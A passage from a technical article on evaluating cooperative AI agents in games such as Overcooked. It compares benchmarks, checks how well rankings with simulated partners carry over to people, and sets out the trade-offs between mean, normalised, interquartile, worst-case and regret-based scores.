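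This can change which agent wins. Suppose one agent scores 100 with the common convention and 40 with each of the other two, while a rival scores 80 with all three. With equal weights, the rival leads 80 to 60. If the weights instead match the 25 people, at 80%, 12% and 8%, the first agent leads 88 to 80. Choosing the most varied set makes the mismatch worse, since it favours partners with unusual demands over those in the middle of the range.

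But if researchers publish a separate score for each partner, an evaluator can change the weights later, for example when someone measures how often each style occurs. Changing the weights cannot make up for a missing style, because there is no score for a partner the agent never met. Rare partners may also matter more than their frequency suggests. A care robot that hurts patients with a tremor is unacceptable even if it works well for most patients.

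### Training for the test

Sharing a set of test partners makes results comparable, but it also lets developers tailor their agents to those partners. For example, anyone can download JaxAHT's test partners, along with a best response to each, and use them in training.

Honest developers can also unintentionally fit their methods to the test partners by trying many training settings and keeping whichever scores best on the test. JaxAHT's benchmark guards against this with a separate group of validation partners, which appear in neither training nor the final test. For most methods and tasks, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best with the validation partners before running the test. The settings made a large difference to the scores, so choosing them on the test partners could have inflated some methods' scores considerably.

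Separate sets of partners can still contain the same kinds of partner. JaxAHT's validation partners come from the same four training methods as its trained test partners, and some methods in the benchmark generate their training partners the same way. ZSC-Eval has a similar overlap with hidden-utility self-play (HSP), since both train partners on random event rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and built ZSC-Eval on HSP's code. Across nine kitchens and three sizes of training pool, HSP came first in 13 of 27 rankings, more than any other method.

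That lead may be partly due to familiarity, but some evidence counts against a simple version of this explanation. In the football game, where the test partners also came from event rewards, HSP performed about as well as three other methods. In JaxAHT, L-BRDiv supplied some of the test partners but was not among the strongest methods overall. Wang and colleagues also report that their rankings in two kitchens were close to those from games with people, whose play did not come from event rewards.

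Hiding the partners, as Dizdarević and colleagues do with their Hanabi proxies, gives stronger protection. But outsiders then cannot examine the partners to find out why an agent failed with one of them, or to check that the set is as varied as its makers believe.

As a compromise, an evaluator using a procedure like ZSC-Eval's could publish the event list, the code and one set of partners, then draw new weights and train a private set for the final test. Developers could prepare for the general type of partner, as HSP does, but could not memorise the individual partners in the test. The private set would need its own best responses and diversity checks, and the evaluator would have to retire it once enough developers had tuned their agents to its scores.

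## Whether rankings carry over from one partner set to another

Games with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers would like to compare training methods with simulated partners and bring in people only at the end. That works if the methods rank the same with both kinds of partner, but the results may match only in part. The same method may come first with both partner sets while the others change order. The whole order may also stay the same while the best method's lead is wide with one set and narrow with the other. Someone choosing a single agent to deploy needs to know only which is best, but someone deciding whether an improvement is worth making needs to know how large it is.

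*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. But a few studies have tested the same methods with several kinds of partner, and their results give a rough idea of whether rankings carry over.

### Five methods with four kinds of partner

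Wang and colleagues checked their designed partners against people. They recruited 152 participants through a university platform and kept data from 145. Each person played a game of about a minute with each of seven agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, in random order. The published comparison covers five of the methods: hidden-utility self-play (HSP), fictitious co-play (FCP), plain self-play (SP), maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) and COLE. MEP resembles FCP but also rewards its training partners for varied behaviour. COLE, which Li and colleagues tested with 130 students, builds its pool of training partners step by step, concentrating on those hardest to cooperate with.

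The table ranks the methods from best to worst separately for people, designed partners, a human proxy and trained self-play agents. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation with the order found with people, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for the exact reverse.

| Kitchen | Test partners | Order, best to worst | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, SP | |
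| Coordination Ring | Designed partners | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, SP | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, SP | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | MEP, COLE, FCP, HSP, SP | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, SP | |
| Counter Circuit | Designed partners | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, SP | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, SP | 0.60 |
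| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | COLE, FCP, MEP, HSP, SP | 0.10 |

The correlation depends on d, the difference between a method's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of methods. Take people and self-play agents in Counter Circuit. HSP goes from first to fourth and COLE from fourth to first, so each has a d of 3. The other three methods keep their places. The squares add up to 9 + 9 = 18, and with five methods n(n² − 1) is 120, so the correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.10.

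In Coordination Ring, MEP ranks first with all four partner sets. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranks first with both people and designed partners, MEP with the human proxy, and COLE with self-play agents. A researcher who chose a method there by testing with self-play agents would have picked COLE, which came fourth of five with people.

In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, COLE was often the weakest method overall but did best with partners trained by ordinary self-play. *JaxAHT* suggests that this is because COLE's own training partners resemble them. That can't be the whole explanation, since fictitious co-play also trains with self-play agents but came only second with them in Counter Circuit.

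### What a comparison of five methods can establish

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because there are only five methods. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. The human order itself and the four orders that swap two neighbours in it all correlate with the human order at 0.9 or higher, so a random order would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time.

Plain self-play also inflates the figures, because it comes last in every row. Most of the partner sets in this field were built to expose its rigid habits, so a new one earns little credit for putting it last again. Without self-play, the correlations with people are:

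| Kitchen | Designed partners | Human proxy | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

With four methods, a random order reaches a rank correlation of 0.8 one time in six. For the designed partners, the two kitchens together give better evidence. If the order were random in each kitchen, a match this close across both would occur about 1.2% of the time (in 7 of 576 combinations). This calculation treats the kitchens as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since the same methods competed in both.

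There is less evidence that designed partners predict human results better than the proxy does. Both sets of partners rank the methods in the same order in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, the only difference is that HSP and MEP swap first and third place. The designed partners' advantage is therefore based on the order of two methods in one kitchen, and ranks don't show how much those methods' results with people differed.

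The designed partners resemble HSP's training partners, but this comparison gives no sign that the resemblance helped HSP. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher with the designed partners than with people, but it also ranked one place higher with the human proxy than with people.

Recruiting more people would not make up for comparing too few methods. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a different game alone and with four types of agent, partly to see whether the agents' cross-play order holds with people. That is enough people to estimate each agent's score fairly precisely. But four types of agent have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and a result with one neighbouring pair swapped would be inconclusive.

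### The kitchen changes the order too

In Wang and colleagues' results, the ranking with human partners differs between the two kitchens. HSP was third in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit, while MEP went from first to third. The two human rankings correlate at 0.60, the same as the human and proxy rankings in Counter Circuit, so moving the same people to another kitchen changed the order as much as replacing them with a proxy did.

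The order also varied across Wang and colleagues' 27 benchmark rankings, all of which used designed partners. FCP, COLE and TrajeDi (which rewards its training partners for playing out games differently) each finished in every place from first to seventh at least once. Only self-play had a nearly fixed position, finishing last in 22 rankings.

Some of that movement is probably noise. Wang and colleagues found that the methods score nearly the same on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. When scores are that close, a tiny difference can move a method several places, so a low rank correlation between partner sets on these layouts doesn't mean that changing partners has an important effect on how the methods compare.

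### Two new methods that won with every partner set

Two studies from 2026 each introduce a new training method and test it with three types of partner: other agents, human proxies and people. In both studies, the new method ranked first overall with every type.

The method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trains partners to avoid particular situations in the game, such as a certain spot in the kitchen. Each partner has to find another way to deliver the soup, and the ego agent learns to work with all of them. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five, both with people and with human proxies. The earlier methods did well only in particular kitchens, which suggests that the rankings below first place were not stable.

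The study also counted what the agents did in the games with people. The table shows two of these counts and the cross-play scores, averaged over the five kitchens, for six of the methods. E3T trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random moves, and GAMMA trains an agent with simulated partners drawn from a generative model of recorded play.

| Method | Average cross-play score | Ingredients put in pots, per game with people | Soups delivered, per game with people |
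|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

State blocking ranks first in every column, but the order of the other methods changes when they are ranked by soups delivered. Fictitious co-play drops from second to joint fourth, E3T rises from fifth to second, and MEP rises from last to third.

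However, those counts probably include only the agent's deliveries. A soup takes three ingredients, so E3T's 2.6 soups would need 7.8 ingredients, but the count is only 7.3. The people must have added the rest, so the count evidently leaves out their work. An agent that fills the pots and lets the person serve would then have few deliveries even if the team did well. Fictitious co-play may be such an agent, since it ranks second in ingredients put in pots. The counts show that agents shared the work with people in different ways, but they aren't enough to rank the teams below first place.

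In cross-play, each agent is scored with partners trained separately by the same method, so E3T's low score may reflect its partners as much as its own ability. The human evaluation compared the methods more evenly because the same forty people played with every method.

The average also depends heavily on one kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents from different runs averaged 499 points together, compared with 493 for state blocking and 64 for MEP. Without that kitchen, self-play falls from third to last of the six.

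The second study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, introduces cross-environment co-play. This method trains a pool of self-play agents, then trains the ego agent with that pool, using many computer-generated kitchens at both stages. The ego agent also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later, which requires it to partly anticipate its partner's next action.

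Seventy-three people, randomly assigned to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, each played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six methods, so each method had around 36 games per kitchen. Cross-environment co-play scored significantly higher than every other method in both kitchens. It also had the highest average over the five standard kitchens in cross-play and with human proxies, although it had never trained in those kitchens and most of the other methods had. People rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

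The paper discusses only the new method's lead, so it supports the claim that the same method ranks first across partner sets but doesn't establish whether the other methods kept their order.

Even agreement on the winner calls for caution, because in both studies the winner is the method that the paper introduces. The same was true when fictitious co-play led with every partner set in its inventors' own tests. Researchers are more likely to publish a new method, and to present it as an advance, if it wins everywhere, so such papers will tend to show agreement on first place even if it is uncommon among methods in general. The state-blocking method also had its two main settings tuned separately for each kitchen, while each earlier method used one configuration. Extra tuning can produce a lead that holds with every partner, and we can learn little about the partners from such a lead.

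Neither study included the other's method, so they do not show which of the two winners is better.

### Agreement on the winner can hide a change in the gap

The same method can rank first with two partner sets but lead by very different margins. In Coordination Ring, when agents play with their own copies, state blocking ranks first with 333 points and self-play second with 287, a lead of 16%. When agents play with unfamiliar partners from other training runs, state blocking still ranks first, but it scores 316 and self-play scores 41, a nearly eightfold difference.

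In a simpler game from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, small differences in self-play scores did not predict the large differences in cross-play. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals, so they need to agree on who goes where. In self-play, where agents play with copies of themselves, all six methods scored between 943 and 990 points, and state blocking came fourth with 982. In cross-play, where they play with strangers, state blocking came first with 957, and the next best method, fictitious co-play, scored 236.

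*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a similar result in a foraging game where two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. When both were new, an agent trained by self-play across many goal positions scored about half as much as one trained by cross-environment co-play. The self-play agent did well with new positions and a familiar partner, so most of its difficulty came from the new partner.

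### A benchmark with no overall winner

No method was best on every task in the *JaxAHT* benchmark, which was not designed to promote a new method. The researchers compared methods on two versions of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and Mini Hanabi, a version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. They tuned every method and gave methods of the same type equal amounts of training on each task. The three strongest methods overall were fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and ROTATE, which keeps generating new partners that the current agent handles badly. Each of the three came first on at least one task.

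Fictitious co-play did surprisingly well, given that researchers had developed several of its rivals to overcome its weaknesses. The JaxAHT researchers suspect that earlier comparisons controlled the amount of training less strictly. If so, differences in training, rather than in partners, explain some of the disagreements between published rankings.

Each game in the benchmark has its own partner set, so when different methods win on different games, the cause could be the game or the partners. The results for individual partner types, such as COLE's better scores with self-play agents, are more direct evidence that partners matter.

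The researchers also tested whether building an explicit model of its teammate helps an agent. They compared an ordinary learning agent with a memory of the game so far to two agents, LIAM and MeLIBA, that also learn to infer a compact description of the teammate from its play. They trained each agent once with a pool of partners made by fictitious co-play and once with a pool made by CoMeDi, whose partners follow more varied conventions.

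| Task | Result of modelling the teammate |
|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging, both versions | Little or no benefit |
| Mini Hanabi | Clearly lower scores than the ordinary agent |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | Both modelling agents ahead of the ordinary agent |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | MeLIBA well ahead of the other two |

*JaxAHT* attributes this to roles. In Overcooked, an agent should deliver soup if its partner carries onions and carry onions if its partner delivers soup, so it benefits from working out which partner it has. In the other two games, an agent with a memory may learn enough about its teammate without a separate model, and training that model may interfere with learning to score.

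The paper is less clear about how the training partners affect the ranking. In its detailed account, MeLIBA led in Overcooked after training with either pool, but according to its summary, modelling teammates helps only after training with the more varied pool. Either way, testing only on Overcooked would favour teammate modelling, and testing only on Mini Hanabi would count against it.

### Using cheap partners to make a shortlist

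Researchers can still use simulated partners to reduce the number of games played with people, by eliminating weak methods rather than choosing the best one. In Wang and colleagues' rankings, the top two methods with the human proxy in Counter Circuit were MEP and fictitious co-play, so a shortlist of two would have dropped HSP, the method that did best with people. A shortlist of three would have kept the best method with people in both kitchens and cut the number of games with people by two fifths.

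Ranking the methods with the designed partners would have made a shortlist of one enough in both layouts. Ranking them with self-play agents would have left HSP off a shortlist of three in Counter Circuit, and a shortlist of four would have left out only plain self-play.

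## How to combine scores from many partners

Two evaluators can use the same partners and games and still disagree about which agent is better, because they summarise the scores differently. The usual summary is the raw mean of the team scores. It counts a point earned with a strong partner the same as a point earned with a weak one, although a team with a strong partner can earn many more points.

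The common correction is to use normalised scores. For each partner,

normalised score = J(ego, partner) / J(best response, partner),

so an ego agent scores 1 if it does as well as any agent could with that partner. Wang and colleagues call their summary of these ratios best-response proximity, or BR-Prox. They combine the ratios with an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. *JaxAHT* takes the ordinary mean of the same ratios.

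Other evaluators look at the worst case across partners, measured by either the agent's lowest score or its largest regret. Regret is the score the best response to a partner gets with that partner, minus the agent's own score with that partner.

### An invented example

Suppose agents A and B each play with three cooks, Dan, Eve and Finn. The numbers are invented, and the normalised scores are in brackets.

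| Partner | Best response | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 200 | 180 (0.90) | 130 (0.65) |
| Eve | 100 | 50 (0.50) | 70 (0.70) |
| Finn | 40 | 10 (0.25) | 36 (0.90) |

The winner depends on the summary:

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 80 | 78.7 | A |
| Normalised mean | 0.55 | 0.75 | B |
| Lowest score | 10 | 36 | B |
| Lowest normalised score | 0.25 | 0.65 | B |
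| Largest regret | 50 | 70 | A |

The two means disagree because normalising changes how much a point counts with each partner. After normalising, a point earned with Finn counts five times as much as one earned with Dan. The normalised mean ranks the agents exactly as a weighted mean of the raw scores would, with weights of 12.5% for Dan, 25% for Eve and 62.5% for Finn.

If the kitchen's owner wants as much soup as possible and the three cooks work equally often, A is the better choice, however little it achieves with Finn. If the aim is to measure how well an agent adapts to whoever it meets, B is better. Whether to normalise therefore depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure.

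Subtracting the best response's score works differently from dividing by it. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE* that with fixed partners and weights, the agent with the highest mean score also has the lowest mean regret, because the best responses' scores do not depend on the agent. In the example, A's mean regret is 33.3 and B's is 34.7, so A leads by the same 1.3 points as on the raw mean.

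The choice of summary does not always matter. In the football game in ZSC-Eval, the seven methods rank almost identically by goals and by BR-Prox. For example, hidden-utility self-play averaged 0.40 goals and a BR-Prox of 0.80, while plain self-play averaged 0.09 goals and a BR-Prox of 0.20. Here, normalising mainly made the numbers easier to interpret, because 0.40 goals seems poor unless the reader knows that the best responses scored only slightly more.

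### Errors in the best response

The main weakness of normalising is that researchers can only estimate the best response in a game as large as Overcooked. They do this by training an agent with one partner. If the agent doesn't learn the best way to play with that partner, the denominator is too small and every ego agent's normalised score with that partner is too high.

*JaxAHT* describes a fairly careful attempt to avoid this. The researchers reused the games from their diversity check and, for each partner, took the highest score that any of the best responses had achieved. For a few hand-written foraging partners, they could program the perfect teammate, so they didn't need an estimate.

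Even so, some agents in their benchmark beat the estimates. These agents had trained with a variety of partners but never with the test partner, yet they did better than a best response, which had trained only with that partner. The researchers suggest that skills learned with other partners carried over, and that some test partners are hard to learn with from scratch. The amount of training may also have mattered, since each best response trained for 10 million timesteps and the benchmark's ego agents trained for at least 30 million.

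The researchers then raised the estimates to the best score any agent had achieved with each partner. This removes scores above 1, but it ties the scale to the agents in the comparison. If a stronger agent later sets new records, every older agent's normalised score will fall, although none has changed. A paper that reports normalised scores should therefore also publish the raw scores and the denominators.

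In the invented example, suppose the best possible score with Finn is really 80 instead of 40. A's normalised score with him falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and B's from 0.90 to 0.45. The normalised means become 0.51 for A and 0.60 for B, so B's lead shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.09. An error can also widen B's lead, which grows to 0.24 if the estimate for Finn is right but the best possible score with Dan is really 400.

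Worst-case regret is sensitive to the same error. If the best score for Finn is 80, A's regret with him rises from 30 to 70, tying B's largest regret. Mean regret is safer for comparing agents because raising a best response's score adds the same amount to both agents' regret, so the gap between them stays the same.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Wang and colleagues took the interquartile mean from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which examines how researchers compare learning methods across many tasks, such as a set of Atari video games. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, pooled across all tasks and training runs.

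A single extreme result can dominate a mean. On the game James Bond, for example, two methods scored above 50 on a scale where an average human scores 1. The median avoids this problem, but it would not change if a method scored zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean, which trims the results at both ends, is a compromise, and it gives steadier estimates than the median when there are only a few training runs.

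The argument for trimming extreme scores is weaker when the scores come from different partners rather than different tasks. A score normalised by the best response cannot go much above 1, so there are no extremely high scores to trim. Nearly all the extreme scores are low, and those are the failures to cooperate that the test should detect.

Two more invented agents, C and D, are each tested with eight partners. C has a normalised score of 0.8 with six partners and zero with the other two, while D scores 0.7 with all eight. D has the higher ordinary mean, 0.7 to 0.6. The interquartile mean drops C's two zeros and two of its 0.8 scores, so C leads by 0.8 to 0.7.

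Wang and colleagues accept that one number cannot show how much an agent's scores vary between partners, so they recommend also reporting the interquartile range, which is the range of the middle 50% of scores. This helps when the scores are widely spread, but it leaves out the same lowest quarter of scores as the interquartile mean. Both figures can therefore look excellent even if an agent fails completely with three of 20 partners.

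A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, avoids this gap by plotting the share of results above each possible score. At 0.5, D's curve would be at 100% and C's at 75%, so C's two failures would be visible. With only 20 or 30 partners, listing every score is also practical.

### Lower normalised scores with expert partners

Normalising can reveal a weakness that is not visible in raw scores. Agent B earns far more points with Dan than with Finn, but it gets only 65% of the points possible with Dan, compared with 90% with Finn.

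Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Overcooked. They divided their test partners by how well each one plays with a copy of itself, calling those above the median "expert" and the rest "moderate". The training methods they tested had lower BR-Prox with expert partners. Enlarging the pool of training partners also helped less with expert partners than with moderate ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the methods do not produce enough different kinds of skilled training partners, even when the pool grows.

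That explanation is plausible, since a pool can easily gain variety from partners who are merely clumsy in different ways. But the division into experts and moderates is imperfect, and some "moderate" partners may be specialists rather than weak players. A cook who only serves soup does terribly with a copy of itself, because nobody fills the pots, but may be an excellent partner for an agent that fills them.

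Errors in the best responses could also contribute. If moderate partners are harder to learn with, the best-response scores for them will be too low more often, which would inflate the agents' normalised scores with them.

### The case for the worst case

Averages let success with one partner make up for failure with another, which is unacceptable in some uses. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives the example of surgery, where the priority is to keep results above a certain level.

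The lowest score also has an advantage when nobody knows how often the agent will meet each partner. A weighted average can never be lower than the lowest score in it, so an agent whose lowest score is 36 will average at least 36 whatever the weights.

This guarantee covers only the partners in the test. Villin and colleagues proved that it extends to partners who behave almost identically to those tested, but with a margin of error that grows with the square of the game's length. In an Overcooked game of 400 timesteps with 20 points a soup, the proof guarantees the result to within one soup only if a new partner's action probabilities differ from a tested partner's by less than about one part in 80,000. Real differences between similar partners may affect the score much less than the margin allows, but the proof doesn't show this.

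The main objection to using the lowest score is that one odd partner can decide the result. If a partner stands in front of the serving counter all game, every agent scores zero with them, so the lowest score no longer distinguishes between agents.

Villin and colleagues show a milder version of the problem in three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players have separate rewards, so this is not ad hoc teamwork in the strict sense, but the game is small enough for exact calculation. They trained one agent for each summary and tested all three with the same nine training partners and with copies of themselves.

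| What the agent was trained for | Mean score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest lowest score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each agent did best on the summary it was trained on. One of the partners always defects, and no agent can get more than 3 points with that partner. The agent trained to maximize its lowest score reached this limit by mostly defecting, and it never learned how to play with a partner willing to cooperate. Two copies that always defect get 3 points each, while two that always cooperate get 12 each. That difference would account for the agent's regret of 9.

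However, this agent also had the highest mean with 512 new partners who behaved roughly like the training partners, scoring 8.34 against 8.07 for the agent trained for the mean. In a cooking game, the method that trains agents to raise their lowest score also produced the highest mean, even with the training partners. Villin and colleagues think that concentrating on difficult partners may have helped the agent learn faster. Training for the worst case can therefore help even when only the average matters.

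### Regret and partners who sabotage

Comparing agents by regret removes the effect of the cook who blocks the counter. Even the best response scores zero with that cook, so every agent's regret is zero. Wang, Nativi and colleagues therefore recommend training agents to minimise their largest regret when the partners and their weights are unknown. They consider only competent partners, those with whom the best response reaches a minimum score.

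But a partner can meet this condition and still be unreasonable. Imagine a cook who works well if the other player begins with a particular sequence of moves, but who otherwise does nothing. The best response to this cook scores highly, so the cook counts as competent, yet almost every newcomer scores zero and has a large regret. Wang, Nativi and colleagues call it sabotage when a partner becomes incompetent in situations that arise only with the agent under test. To discourage it, their training method also rewards partners for remaining competent in the situations they reach with that agent. A test that reports the largest regret needs a similar safeguard, because otherwise the least reasonable partner will determine the result.

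Even when all partners are reasonable, an agent may be unable to achieve zero regret with every one of them. In an example from *ROTATE*, two players simultaneously fetch one of two objects each and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that always takes the second object always succeeds with the first partner and never with the second, so its largest regret is 1. An agent that chooses at random has a regret of 0.5 with both.

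Choosing at random therefore gives the best worst-case score. But if 80% of partners take the first object, an agent that always takes the second will succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. If the evaluator has good information about who the partners will be, preparing for the worst case here means accepting a much lower success rate.

### Testing particular situations

Another way to look for serious failures is to list situations that might cause them and test each one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) borrows this idea from software engineering, where programmers write small "unit tests" to check that a program handles unusual inputs.

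Average scores can miss rare failures, even in tests with people. A behaviour that occurs in one game in a thousand will probably not appear in a study of 400 games, but it will occur about a thousand times in a product that plays a million games.

Knott and colleagues wrote tests for four new Overcooked kitchens, in three categories:

- Some tests put the agent in an unusual situation, for example holding the wrong object or in a kitchen with cluttered counters. The right action is roughly the same whoever the partner is.
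- Other tests depend on what the partner is doing. If the partner is carrying a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent has to move.
- The remaining tests require memory. If the partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, the agent has to notice and take over the partner's work.

Each test has several starting positions, because small differences in position can change what a trained agent does. The agent plays each test 50 times, and its score is the share of successes. As a check, Knott and colleagues ran the tests on a hand-built planning program, which passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. No trained agent scored above 65% overall.

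They compared these results with the agents' average scores with 20 simulated people, ten of them clones of human players and ten versions of the planning program. In one experiment, agents started their practice games from situations recorded in games between people. This raised scores in nearly all the test categories, but the average score with simulated people stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with the planning program. An evaluator who looked only at averages would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable.

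Agents trained with a mixture of clones and planning programs had much higher average scores than agents trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think the averages rose because the simulated people were the same kind of mixture.

Hand-written tests, unlike a search for the worst possible partner, can leave out partners who make success impossible. But someone has to think of each situation, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They also left out situations in which several actions would be reasonable. That excludes much of what makes cooperation difficult, such as deciding who fetches the onion and who fetches the dish when both players are free. Such tests are therefore best used to supplement scores from full games.

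### Equal weights or expected use

Giving every partner the same weight is simple and makes results easy to compare, but it assumes the agent will meet each partner equally often. As in the lever game, a different mix of partners can change the winner. In the invented kitchen, B leads on the normalised mean when the three cooks have equal weight. A overtakes B once Dan works more than about 63% of the time, if Eve and Finn split the rest equally.

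An evaluator with good records of who uses a system should weight partners by expected use, so that the combined score estimates how well the system will perform in use. Without such records, precise weights would be guesses that look more certain than they are. The evaluator can inform readers better by reporting results with equal weights and stating how much those weights would have to change for another agent to rank first. Reporting this matters most when the partners were chosen for their diversity.

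Failures with rare partners can also be serious, as with the care robot and its few patients with a tremor, so weighting scores by expected use can understate them. Requiring a minimum score with each partner, then comparing the agents that meet it by their weighted average, handles this better than increasing the weights of rare partners.

### Uncertainty about the partners

A score from many partners is uncertain for two reasons. Another training run might have produced a better or worse agent, and another choice of partners might have suited it more or less. If the partners are a random sample, the variance of the mean is roughly

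(variance between partners) / P + (variance between training runs) / R,

where P is the number of partners and R the number of runs. More training runs reduce only the second term.

Published intervals usually account only for variation between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which keeps the tasks fixed, repeatedly draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones for each task, and recalculates the summary each time. *JaxAHT* uses this method with partners in place of tasks, so its intervals show how much the results might change with new training runs, but not with new partners.

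Confidence intervals can understate even the uncertainty from training. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs, the number Wang and colleagues used for football. The 95% intervals for the five best methods in football already overlap heavily, so their order is very uncertain.

The uncertainty from partners can be much larger than the difference between two agents. In the invented example, A beats B by 50 points with Dan but trails by 20 with Eve and 26 with Finn, so its average lead is 1.3 points. If the three cooks were a random sample of all cooks, the standard error would be about 24 points for that lead and 0.26 for B's lead of 0.20 on the normalised mean. Neither lead would be good evidence of which agent is better with cooks in general, however many times the agents were retrained.

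Designed partners are not a random sample, so a standard error of this kind has no clear meaning for them. A simple alternative is to remove one partner at a time and see whether the ranking changes. Removing Dan changes the leader on the raw mean from A to B, by 53 to 30, and removing Finn changes the leader on the normalised mean from B to A, by 0.70 to 0.675.

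## Whether a drop with new partners shows a failure to coordinate

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents in *OvercookedV2* averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with agents from other training runs. A gap like this can have causes other than an inability to coordinate with new partners. The new partners may be weaker players, or they may lead the agent into situations it never encountered in training. In a kitchen where one cook can do the whole job, the score is poor evidence about cooperation whether or not it drops.

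An agent's performance may drop with a new partner because that partner is weak. This is the easiest explanation to check, by comparing the agent with the best response to the same partner. A weak partner could not explain the whole drop in Carroll and colleagues' simulations. The explanation also fits badly with Wang and colleagues' finding that training methods fall further short of the best response when the partners are experts.

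### Unfamiliar situations

Unfamiliar situations, the rival explanation for Carroll and colleagues' results, can cause a drop that looks like a failure to coordinate. *OvercookedV2* demonstrates this with a variant of a small game called Cat and Dog. Alice presses one of several buttons, and whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on anything beforehand, because Bob can always read the answer from the bulb. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

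To find out how much of the drop in Overcooked has this cause, the researchers trained ten ordinary self-play agents for each layout, and ten more as follows:

1. Pair the ten agents in every combination, let them play, and save every tenth position.
2. Train each agent in self-play, starting every game from a saved position picked at random.
3. Repeat this ten times over the course of training, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

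Two different agents never train together, so they have no chance to settle on a shared convention. These were the average scores:

| Layout | Ordinary agents, with copies | Ordinary agents, with strangers | Added positions, with copies | Added positions, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
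| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The paper concludes that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked mostly because they have seen too few positions, and that the game is therefore an unsuitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

The results support a somewhat weaker claim. In the three layouts with a real gap, the added positions removed 57% of it on average, but only 40% in Coordination Ring. However, the gap there stayed wide partly because the agents also improved with their own copies. With strangers they scored 198, not far below what the ordinary agents scored with copies. The improvement with copies suggests that the ordinary agents had not learned the kitchen very well, a problem unrelated to partners.

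The test was also a little too easy, because the saved positions came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play. Each agent had therefore practised in positions its future partners tend to produce. Sharing one set of positions could also have led the agents to develop similar habits. Taking the positions from a separate group of agents would remove both doubts.

Unfamiliar positions and clashing conventions are hard to tell apart. An agent that always walks clockwise, and trains with a copy that does the same, rarely meets another cook head-on. When it does, the position is new to it because the partner follows a different convention. In a kitchen that both cooks can see in full, an agent that plays well from any position may not need the convention, because it can see where its partner is and go the other way.

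The drop still matters, because a cook that freezes when someone comes towards it is a bad partner whatever the reason. But the result changes the remedy, since practice from more positions may be enough, even if the agent never tries to work out what kind of partner it has.

### Kitchens where more positions are not enough

The researchers then built a harder version of the game, also called OvercookedV2. Each cook sees only the area around it, the required recipe varies at random, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which recipe is wanted. The layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a more complex version:

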